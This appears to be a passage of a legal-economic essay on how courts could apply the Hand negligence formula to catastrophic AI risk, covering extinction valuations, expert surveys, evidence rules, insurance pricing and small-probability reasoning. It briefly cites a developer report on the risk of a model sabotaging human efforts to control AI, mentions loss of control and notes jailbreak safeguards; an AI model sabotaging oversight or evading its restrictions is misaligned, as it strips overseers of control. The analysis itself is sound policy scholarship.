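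The next table applies different assumptions to the same $150 million precaution. It uses $14.2 million per life except where it gives another figure.

| What the court counts | Loss (L) | Break-even probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million deaths at $2 million each | $20 trillion | 1 in 130,000 |
| Ten million deaths | $142 trillion | 1 in 950,000 |
| All 340 million Americans | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 32 million |
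| All 8.2 billion people alive | $116 quadrillion | 1 in 780 million |
| Everyone alive and a trillion future people | $14 quintillion | 1 in 95 billion |

The estimate in the fourth row is high because it applies an American figure to the whole world, and people in poorer countries would pay less for the same reduction in risk. A court might reasonably refuse to value foreign lives at a lower rate, but it would then no longer be measuring what the people at risk would pay. Counting a trillion future people, as the last row does, makes the required probability more than a hundred times smaller.

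### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a federal judge and leading advocate of the Hand formula, tried to price extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Some physicists had considered whether collisions in a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner assumed an annual chance of 1 in 10 million and put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which he regarded as very conservative. The expected cost was therefore $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether the experiments were worthwhile.

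The figure was low, at less than $100,000 for each person then alive, when American agencies valued one statistical life at several million dollars. Posner thought that such values might need a steep discount when the chance of death is extremely small. If so, the table above overstates the loss from extinction by a wide margin. But the same discount would also apply to a one-in-a-million risk of an ordinary accident, which agencies value without it.

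Posner also worked backwards from spending to the probability it implied. The US government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent bioterrorism. He supposed the worst plausible attack would kill 100 million Americans, valued their lives at $7 million each, or $700 trillion in all, and rounded the total up to $1 quadrillion to allow for the harm to everyone else. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives 1 in 500,000. Spending so little made sense only if the yearly chance of such an attack was no higher than that, and Posner suspected it was higher. This is the break-even calculation applied to a government budget, though it assumes the spending would remove the entire risk.

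### Shulman and Thornley's case without future generations

Posner's bioterrorism example counts only living Americans. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley develop that approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They reject future generations as a basis for government policy because, if trillions of future lives are at stake, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now that democratic governments could not impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

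Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley project that the United States could lower the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for at most $400 billion. With 330 million Americans at risk, that would prevent 330,000 expected deaths at about $1.2 million each, less than a tenth of the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life. The 0.1-point estimate depends on informed judgment about risks that nobody has observed, but at the Department's value the benefits would still cover the cost if the program removed only about a twelfth as much risk.

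This is the most useful extinction estimate for a negligence case. It counts only people who could in principle have a claim, values their lives at a figure the government already uses, and still produces a loss in the quadrillions. A plaintiff would not need to persuade a jury to care about people in the distant future.

### Jones on spending to reduce AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what share of national income would be worth spending on existential risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of national output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, people choose how much consumption to give up over a period in order to lower a single risk of extinction at its end. The baseline assumptions are:

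- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation the size of the present population. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, the best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing. His main claim is that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right number is "way bigger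 than anything we're spending now."

The percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. At his figure of $85,000 in annual output per person, spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Under the Hand formula, the program would cost about four times the expected loss it prevents. The model seems to measure spending against ten years of income but value life in multiples of a single year's consumption, which would make safety look about ten times more valuable than it is.

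Even the 1% claim fails the same check with the baseline figures. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost $8,500 per person and prevent about $3,300 of expected harm. It would be worthwhile if the risk were about two and a half times higher, or if the money bought that much more safety. Both are plausible, since many researchers put the risk well above 1% and the first precautions are usually the cheapest. But the result depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley's package passes easily and Jones's baseline fails mainly because their assumptions about this are very different.

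### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Every estimate so far attaches one probability to one loss. A real hazard has a range of possible losses, and the expected harm is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and every tenfold increase in the loss is ten times less likely. A $10 billion loss then has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a $100 billion loss 1 in 10,000. Each size of loss adds $10 million to the expected harm, so if losses have no upper limit, the expected harm is infinite. If every tenfold increase were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would be about $11 million. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get larger.

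Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proved a related result, the "dismal theorem," in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument has four steps.

1. A dollar matters more to people who have less. In a standard model, halving someone's consumption makes the next dollar four times as valuable, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
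2. Nobody knows how variable the future is, so analysts have to estimate it from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare, into a curve with fat tails.
3. To find what an extra dollar in the future is worth today, an analyst multiplies its value in each possible future by the probability of that future. In the worst futures the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.
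4. Society should therefore be willing to give up almost everything now to have slightly more in those futures.

Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally, and he put a floor under consumption, set by a number resembling the value of a statistical life but applied to civilization as a whole. The answer is then finite, but it grows without limit as that number rises. An analyst can get nearly any answer by choosing a value for civilization, and no evidence can settle which value is right.

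William Nordhaus, whose climate-economy models Weitzman was partly criticizing, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He showed that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises steeply enough near zero consumption. He also objected that it implies people would pay without limit to remove any chance of ruin, however small, and they plainly do not behave that way about asteroids. When he put extreme values into his own model, a catastrophe required very high warming, very steep damages and a failure by governments to respond as the evidence came in. The last condition is less reassuring for AI, because a fast-moving pandemic or a loss of control might leave little time to respond.

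Pindyck accepted that catastrophes could justify strict policy but denied that fat tails were the reason. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), he argued that the value of an extra dollar cannot be infinite, even in a disaster. Once an analyst caps that value, the willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. The amount depends on how likely the bad outcomes are and how bad they would be, which an analyst has to estimate for either distribution.

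Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that no court needs to let an infinite estimate of harm decide a case. If only living people count, extinction costs about $116 quadrillion at the official value per life, and the expected harm cannot exceed that. But this limit is so high that Weitzman's worry about arbitrary choices remains. In the example with tenfold steps, stopping at $100 quadrillion gives $90 million of expected harm, of which $50 million comes from losses above $1 trillion. A precaution that removed the whole risk for $60 million would be cost-justified, but a court that ignored losses above $1 trillion would excuse the developer for skipping it.

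## Choosing a probability when experts disagree

A court that has settled on a value for L still needs a value for P, and experts disagree much more about P. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

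### How far the estimates differ

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists spent months debating with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

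The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the latest figures, from a survey held in May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one answer for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers, and another for a world where it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

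| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at about the same death toll.

AI Impacts ran another series of surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about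 half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter at least 25%.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale. On average, their experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events that kill 800 million people.

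The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI and gives a court no single figure to adopt. Some prominent individuals are more pessimistic than the surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also lists an estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said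 that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

Much of this spread comes from differences in the size of the event, the deadline and the assumptions. Wording also affects the answers. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2024 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap in the 2023 answers and warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading companies. Selection can also push estimates up. For example, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5%. But researchers who answered the same question in the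 same survey still disagreed widely, so better surveys would not give a court a single number.

### From the chance of catastrophe to the risk reduction

In the Hand formula, P is how much one untaken precaution by one defendant would have reduced the risk, so none of these figures is P. A precaution might do nothing to reduce a 10% chance of catastrophe, or it might remove nearly all of a 0.1% chance.

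Saeri and colleagues come a little closer, because their experts also estimated the risks in a world where companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. In that world, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 10 percentage points lower, at 12%. This is the combined effect of everyone's efforts, and no survey measures how much of it a single safety step would account for. The researchers also acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. In Ramakrishnan's example, the last safety step costs $150 million and the catastrophe $200 billion, so the break-even probability is 0.075%. If a court started from the 10-point fall and the step accounted for 1% of it, the step would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, which is above break-even. If the step accounted for only 0.5%, it would reduce the risk by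 0.05 points, and the developer could lawfully skip it.

The closest estimate of a specific precaution comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with two safeguards in place:

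- AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.
- The law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

At $14.2 million per death, reducing the annual risk of 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points is worth about $12 billion a year. A plaintiff could use this figure to show that jailbreak protection is valuable. But the estimate combines an industry-wide practice with a legal requirement on other companies, so it does not show what one developer's protection would have achieved.

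A developer could also argue that its precaution would have achieved nothing, because an attacker would have switched to a rival's model. If this argument worked for every developer, none would be negligent, even though together they could have prevented most of the danger. A court could avoid that result by measuring how much the precaution would have reduced the risk if other developers had also taken reasonable care. The Hand formula does not specify whether to assume this, and the choice could matter more than any of the surveys.

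For the largest catastrophes, the dispute over the overall risk matters less than whether a precaution works at all. The rapid-progress forecast of 5% by 2050 is about 0.2% a year, and the deaths of a tenth of humanity would cost about $11.6 quadrillion at the official American value of a statistical life. A precaution costing $150 million a year would therefore be cost-justified if it reduced the yearly risk by one part in 170,000. Under the slow-progress forecast, it would have to reduce the risk by one part in 33,000.

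### Five experts and one precaution

Suppose five qualified experts testify about the $150 million step. They estimate that it would have reduced the probability of the $200 billion catastrophe by 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 percentage points. How the court combines these estimates can decide the case.

| Method | Risk reduction | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to skip the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
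| Highest estimate | 10% | $20 billion | Yes |
| Mean | 2.2% | $4.4 billion | Yes |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.37% | $740 million | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | $200 million | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.063% | $126 million | No |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0001% | $200,000 | No |

The highest estimate contributes 2 of the mean's 2.2 percentage points. On a panel of five, a single estimate of 0.375% or more puts the mean at or above the break-even probability, whatever the other four estimates are.

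The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together, is instead sensitive to very low estimates. If the most skeptical expert had said one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would rise to 0.1% and the developer would be negligent. Few people could explain why they chose one in a million over one in 100,000. If a single expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero and the developer would not be negligent, whatever the other experts said.

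The median is harder to manipulate because one extreme witness barely affects it, but it also discards information. It would still be 0.1% if the two most worried experts had both said 50%.

If the jurors think each expert is equally likely to be right, taking the mean is the only method consistent with the Hand formula. They would be assigning a one-in-five chance to a 10% reduction, a one-in-five chance to a 1% reduction and so on, which makes the expected reduction 2.2%. Franzoni (2015) states the general principle in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* that in standard expected-utility theory, only the average probability matters, not the spread of beliefs around it.

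The best argument for a geometric method is that experts may be making noisy guesses at one true number, with errors proportional to it. Ville Satopää and colleagues, in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), found that averaging the logarithms of experts' odds predicted geopolitical events better than simple averages of their probabilities did. Those events resolved fairly quickly, and few involved one-in-a-million chances, so the finding only weakly supports using the method for catastrophic AI harms.

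Jurors do not have to treat the experts as equally credible. But unless some rule allows them to ignore small chances, they would have to be more than 99% sure that the most worried expert is wrong to disregard that expert's estimate. A 1% chance that the estimate of 10% is right makes the probability of harm at least 0.1%, which is enough to make the step cost-justified.

The choice of method matters less for cheap precautions. Ramakrishnan's basic safety regime costs $10 million, so its break-even probability is 0.005%. If the five experts' estimates also applied to that regime, every method except taking the lowest would lead to a finding of negligence.

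### The burden of proof and the worst credible estimate

A plaintiff in a civil case must prove breach by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the precaution would, more likely than not, have reduced the risk enough to justify its cost. The catastrophe itself need not have been more likely than not.

Jurors could apply this standard by asking whether the risk reduction was probably above 0.075%. Three of the five experts put it above that level, so a juror who trusted them equally would be 60% sure, and the plaintiff would win. With an odd number of equally credible experts, this method always gives the same result as using the median estimate. It ignores how far each estimate is from the break-even point. If two experts said 10% and three said 0.01%, the plaintiff would lose, even though the mean estimate would be 4% and, at that estimate, the step would prevent $8 billion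 in expected harm. If three said 0.08% and two said zero, the plaintiff would win, even though the step would prevent only $96 million in expected harm at the mean estimate.

A better approach is to have jurors decide whether it was more likely than not that a reasonable developer, knowing the range of expert opinion, would have taken the precaution. Breach concerns what a reasonable developer would have done beforehand, and that developer would have taken the high estimates into account without assuming they were correct. This keeps the ordinary burden of proof and still lets jurors consider the size of the disagreement.

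A more cautious court might adopt the most pessimistic credible estimate, which is close to maximin, the decision rule of preparing for the worst case. Franzoni finds some support for caution in a comment on toxic substances in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. It suggests that a court may favor declaring a substance harmful, even if its effects are uncertain, when the potential harm is much greater than the benefit lost by keeping it off the market. But that comment concerns whether a substance causes a disease, not how much care its maker should take. In the example with five experts, the worst estimate would justify spending up to $20 billion on the step. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on which experts the judge considered credible, and a plaintiff could keep searching for a credible expert with a high estimate.

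### Getting an estimate before a jury

Jurors will hear from these experts only if a judge allows it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to screen expert testimony for reliability. Judges consider whether the expert's theory can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method produces errors, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's own word connects it to the data.

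Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 clarifies that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Before then, some judges had treated weak factual support as a matter for the jury to weigh.

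A court would probably exclude a bare opinion that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Nobody can test it, nobody knows its error rate, and the surveys show that the field has not accepted it. An expert could use the surveys to testify reliably about what researchers believe, but not about whether they are right. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize belief and are not calibrated against real events. A lawyer could also ask language models, which gave about 10% when researchers put the extinction question to them. But these models learn from human writing, including writing about the surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

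Forecasters with track records have more to offer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the result of a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site, which tested whether access to large language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk converged. Rule 702 lets a witness qualify through skill or experience, so a judge could admit a superforecaster who knew less biology than the specialists. However, most experts in the institute's biosecurity study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

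A careful plaintiff would use narrower testimony, such as an expert's description of tests in which a safeguard blocked a measured share of jailbreak attempts, and leave the jury to judge how much that mattered. The plaintiff does not need a numerical P, since courts usually decide breach without one, as the Louisiana court did in the radio antenna case. But a plaintiff who cannot get any expert testimony admitted on a technical question will often lose before trial, and excluding an uncertain estimate then has the same effect as setting P at zero.

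Rule 702 governs only federal courts. Several of the suits against AI developers that Ramakrishnan lists are in California's state courts, which apply their own test. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges there may also exclude speculative opinions. New York's state courts still use an older test that depends mainly on whether the field generally accepts the expert's method.

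### Developers' own estimates

The defendant may already have published its own assessment of the risk. The federal hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when an opponent offers it, and state rules are broadly similar. AI developers make many such statements, mostly in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. In a pilot report later that year, Anthropic described the risk that the same model would sabotage human efforts to control AI as "very low, but not completely negligible." *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two further Anthropic risk reports, from February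 and August 2026, the second in redacted form. A plaintiff could seek the unredacted version during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but a judge might restrict who could read it.

These documents are strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. A company that has tested for weapons assistance cannot easily claim it never considered the possibility. The documents can also be used to identify untaken precautions if they list measures the company considered but did not adopt.

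Verbal ratings and test scores are weaker evidence of P itself. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand, which is above the break-even probability of about one in 1,300 for the $150 million step, or one in a million, which is far below it. A test score also doesn't convert directly into a probability. In the institute's study of the laboratory trial, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak only to double.

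Employees' remarks may also count. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The federal rules treat a current employee's statement as the employer's if it concerns a matter within the scope of the job. Anthropic could object that this was Hubinger's personal view and that it concerned AI in general, not a precaution the company had skipped. Jacob Coxon, who issued a similar warning as he resigned from Anthropic the same week, could testify, but a statement he made after leaving would not count as the company's.

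Negligence law applies the standard of a reasonable person, so the defendant's own estimate does not set P. If it did, a complacent company would have a lower duty than a worried one. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), an English court rejected a farmer's defense that he had used his best judgment about a haystack that caught fire. A defendant's low estimate is therefore no defense if a reasonable developer would have reached a higher one. A high estimate can still count against the defendant, because a developer that believed a danger was serious had more reason to act.

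### Whether liability discourages looking for danger

This asymmetry supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A company that finds a danger must either pay to fix it or create evidence against itself, while one that never looks may avoid both. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse," and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

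Recent lawsuits show how plaintiffs can use a company's internal safety concerns against it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from a chatbot, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its model into one week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. These are only allegations, but a lawyer reading them might advise a company to keep fewer written records of safety disputes.

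*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cites research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers supported that view. It also describes the danger of following formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge, as Japan's nuclear industry tended to do before the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

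Both arguments can be right about different companies. Records help a developer that found a danger and dealt with it, but hurt one that released the model anyway. A company therefore has the strongest incentive not to look for dangers when it suspects that dealing with them would be expensive.

Negligence law offers a partial remedy by treating the failure to investigate as an untaken precaution. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held an asbestos manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and said that it had a duty to test its products. A plaintiff can argue that an AI developer should have run a dangerous-capability test, but would then have to show what the test would probably have revealed, which is difficult for a danger that nobody has seen. California's SB 53 also makes it harder for large developers to stay silent by requiring them to publish summaries of their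 catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But a summary is easier to write cautiously than an internal report, and the statute does not specify how thoroughly a company must investigate.

### Disagreement as a cost in itself

Economists call a risk ambiguous when people do not know its probability. The Hand formula uses a single number for P, so it leaves out ambiguity. Many people would pay to avoid ambiguity, however, and several models of accident law include this preference.

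Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) considers a person who might cause an accident but does not know its probability. An optimist takes less care and a pessimist takes more, so neither strict liability nor negligence generally produces the right amount. Negligence tends to work better, because the prospect of escaping liability altogether can outweigh a moderate error of belief. Surajeet Chakravarty and David Kelsey later extended the model to accidents that victims can also help prevent. Franzoni notes that they focused on care that reduces the size of the harm rather than its probability. An AI developer could take this kind of care by releasing a model to a few users first, so that any failure would affect fewer people.

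In Franzoni's own model, each victim bears two costs beyond the expected loss. One is a risk premium, which reflects the uncertainty about whether the accident will happen. The other is an ambiguity premium, which grows with the variance of the victim's beliefs about the accident's probability. Suppose two precautions would each lower the average estimate of a catastrophe's probability from 0.5% to 0.1%, but expert estimates would range from 0.05% to 0.15% after the first and from zero to 0.4% after the second. Under the Hand formula the two precautions are equally valuable, but in Franzoni's model the first is worth more to people who dislike ambiguity.

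Franzoni concludes that victims' dislike of ambiguity raises the proper standard of care if, and only if, more care narrows the spread of their beliefs. Scientific uncertainty therefore doesn't always justify greater caution. Tests that reveal what a model can do are likely to narrow the spread. A novel safeguard whose reliability experts dispute might lower the average estimate of the probability of harm but widen the spread, in which case victims' dislike of ambiguity would be a reason against it.

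Whether a court should give weight to ambiguity aversion depends partly on whether the aversion is a mistake. In Franzoni's reading, Teitelbaum treats it as a cognitive bias, which the law might try to correct. Franzoni regards it as a rational response to doubtful estimates, so the resulting anxiety counts as a real cost of the risk. That seems reasonable for people who face a danger that experts cannot measure. But the model's approximations hold only for small losses, and the model does not cover risks that science cannot yet know about. It is therefore more useful for ranking precautions than for deciding how much a developer should spend on preventing a mass-casualty event.

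### Insurance prices and Dark Speculation

An insurer that misjudges a probability loses money, so its prices are useful evidence. A premium divided by the coverage gives a rough upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the probability of a full payout, because the premium also includes expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. The discount for taking a precaution is even more useful because it directly reflects how much the insurer thinks the precaution reduces the risk. If $1 billion of coverage costs $6 million a year without a safety regime and $2.5 million with it, the discount implies that the regime lowers the annual probability of a full payout by about 0.35 percentage points, provided the insurer's other charges stay the same.

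Insurance prices are less informative where the law limits liability. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Premiums under such a cap reflect little of the risk of the worst accidents. Insurers of AI also have no record of catastrophic losses to work from.

Carpenter and colleagues designed Dark Speculation, their plan to pair scenario writers with insurance underwriters, for this situation. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies on past losses counts only the last group. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the first group to the second, where underwriters can estimate their frequency and cost.

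Carpenter and colleagues base their model on a standard one in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total harm over a period is the sum of those losses. Underwriters can't estimate the rate or the range of losses until someone has described what the event would look like. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want detailed narratives that explain what causes each disaster and what might have prevented it. These narratives would suit a negligence case, because underwriters could price the same scenario with and without a particular safeguard. The difference between the estimated probabilities would be the risk reduction.

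People tend to find detailed stories more believable, even though every added detail makes an event less likely. The underwriters' independence from the writers should help, and Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. Their paper is a proposal with a theoretical model, so there is no evidence yet that underwriters would price AI scenarios accurately. Underwriters would still be using their judgment, and a court applying Rule 702 could object that nobody knows how often that judgment is wrong.

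The main advantage for a court would be that underwriters who priced the scenarios before a model's release could not be influenced by knowledge of the disaster that followed. But a developer that commissioned the exercise would create a record of every danger it had foreseen, so its lawyers might advise against it. A public agency could run the exercise for the whole industry instead, but its estimates would describe a typical developer, and the plaintiff would still have to show how much safer the defendant could have been.

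## Probabilities too small to count

Even when the evidence on a precaution is good, it may show that the precaution would have reduced the chance of catastrophe by only a tiny amount. The Hand formula gives a court no point at which to stop counting. Critics of expected-value reasoning call the result fanatical, and their objection rests on three premises:

1. A developer is negligent whenever it skips a precaution that costs less than the risk reduction multiplied by the loss.
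2. The loss has no ceiling, since a catastrophe could always kill more people or prevent more future people from living.
3. No honest witness can put the chance of a physically possible catastrophe at exactly zero.

Together they imply that, for any burden and any probability above zero, some loss is large enough to make the precaution compulsory. A developer might have to close down because of a one-in-a-trillion scenario if the harm were bad enough. Weitzman's dismal theorem also depends on leaving out a ceiling on losses. Philosophers mostly discuss the problem in terms of gains, but *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states it for losses too, saying that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject at least one of the premises.

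### Pascal's mugging, in the alley and in court

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. The argument involves no infinite quantities. It works because Pascal's probability stays the same however much the mugger promises, so a large enough promise will always outweigh the value of the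 wallet.

A lawyer could try the same thing. Suppose an injured plaintiff argues that an AI developer should have run another safety test, and her expert testifies that the test would have lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. The developer's witness has to admit that the true figure might not be zero. Assume for now that the court may count a risk that did not cause the plaintiff's injury.

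If the court counts only people now alive, the loss is about $116 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk is worth only $116,000, enough to justify a modest test. Counting a trillion future people raises the figure to about $14 million. In other work, Bostrom has suggested that Earth could support at least ten quadrillion future lives, and on that count the developer should have spent up to $142 billion. The amount rises with the number of people counted, even though the expert has learned nothing more about the danger.

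Unlike the mugger in Bostrom's alley, the expert would not need to mention magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. Testimony about AI would look more like Balfour's version than Bostrom's.

### Cricket balls and burning oil

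English law has a more developed rule for small risks than American law does, drawn mainly from two cases. In the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground cleared a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch and struck Bessie Stone outside her house, almost 100 yards away. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that six balls had been hit out of the ground in 38 years. The Lords decided that the club had not been negligent, and Lord Porter explained that a remote possibility of injury is not enough to make a defendant liable. Lord Reid thought the case close to the borderline and would have decided it the other way if the risk had been anything other than "extremely small."

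The phrase "extremely small" covers risks far larger than those in the courtroom mugging. If one in a hundred of the balls that left the ground in *Bolton* had hit somebody, the club would have injured a person about once every 630 years. That is a yearly chance of 0.16%, twice the break-even probability for the last safety step in Ramakrishnan's example. A court that treated "extremely small" as a fixed threshold would excuse nearly every AI developer. English judges do not read *Bolton* that way. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a High Court case about a woman hit in the eye by a cricket ball in a London park, the judge quoted a leading textbook's warning that *Bolton* does not mean a low likelihood of harm can always reasonably be disregarded. The severity of the harm and the cost of precautions matter too.

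The other case is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an Australian appeal decided in London. In October 1951, careless engineers on the *Wagon Mound* let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow from the ship into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the work, obtained assurances that it was safe, and started again. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because a piece of hot metal landed on something flammable floating in it. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and rejected the negligence claim.

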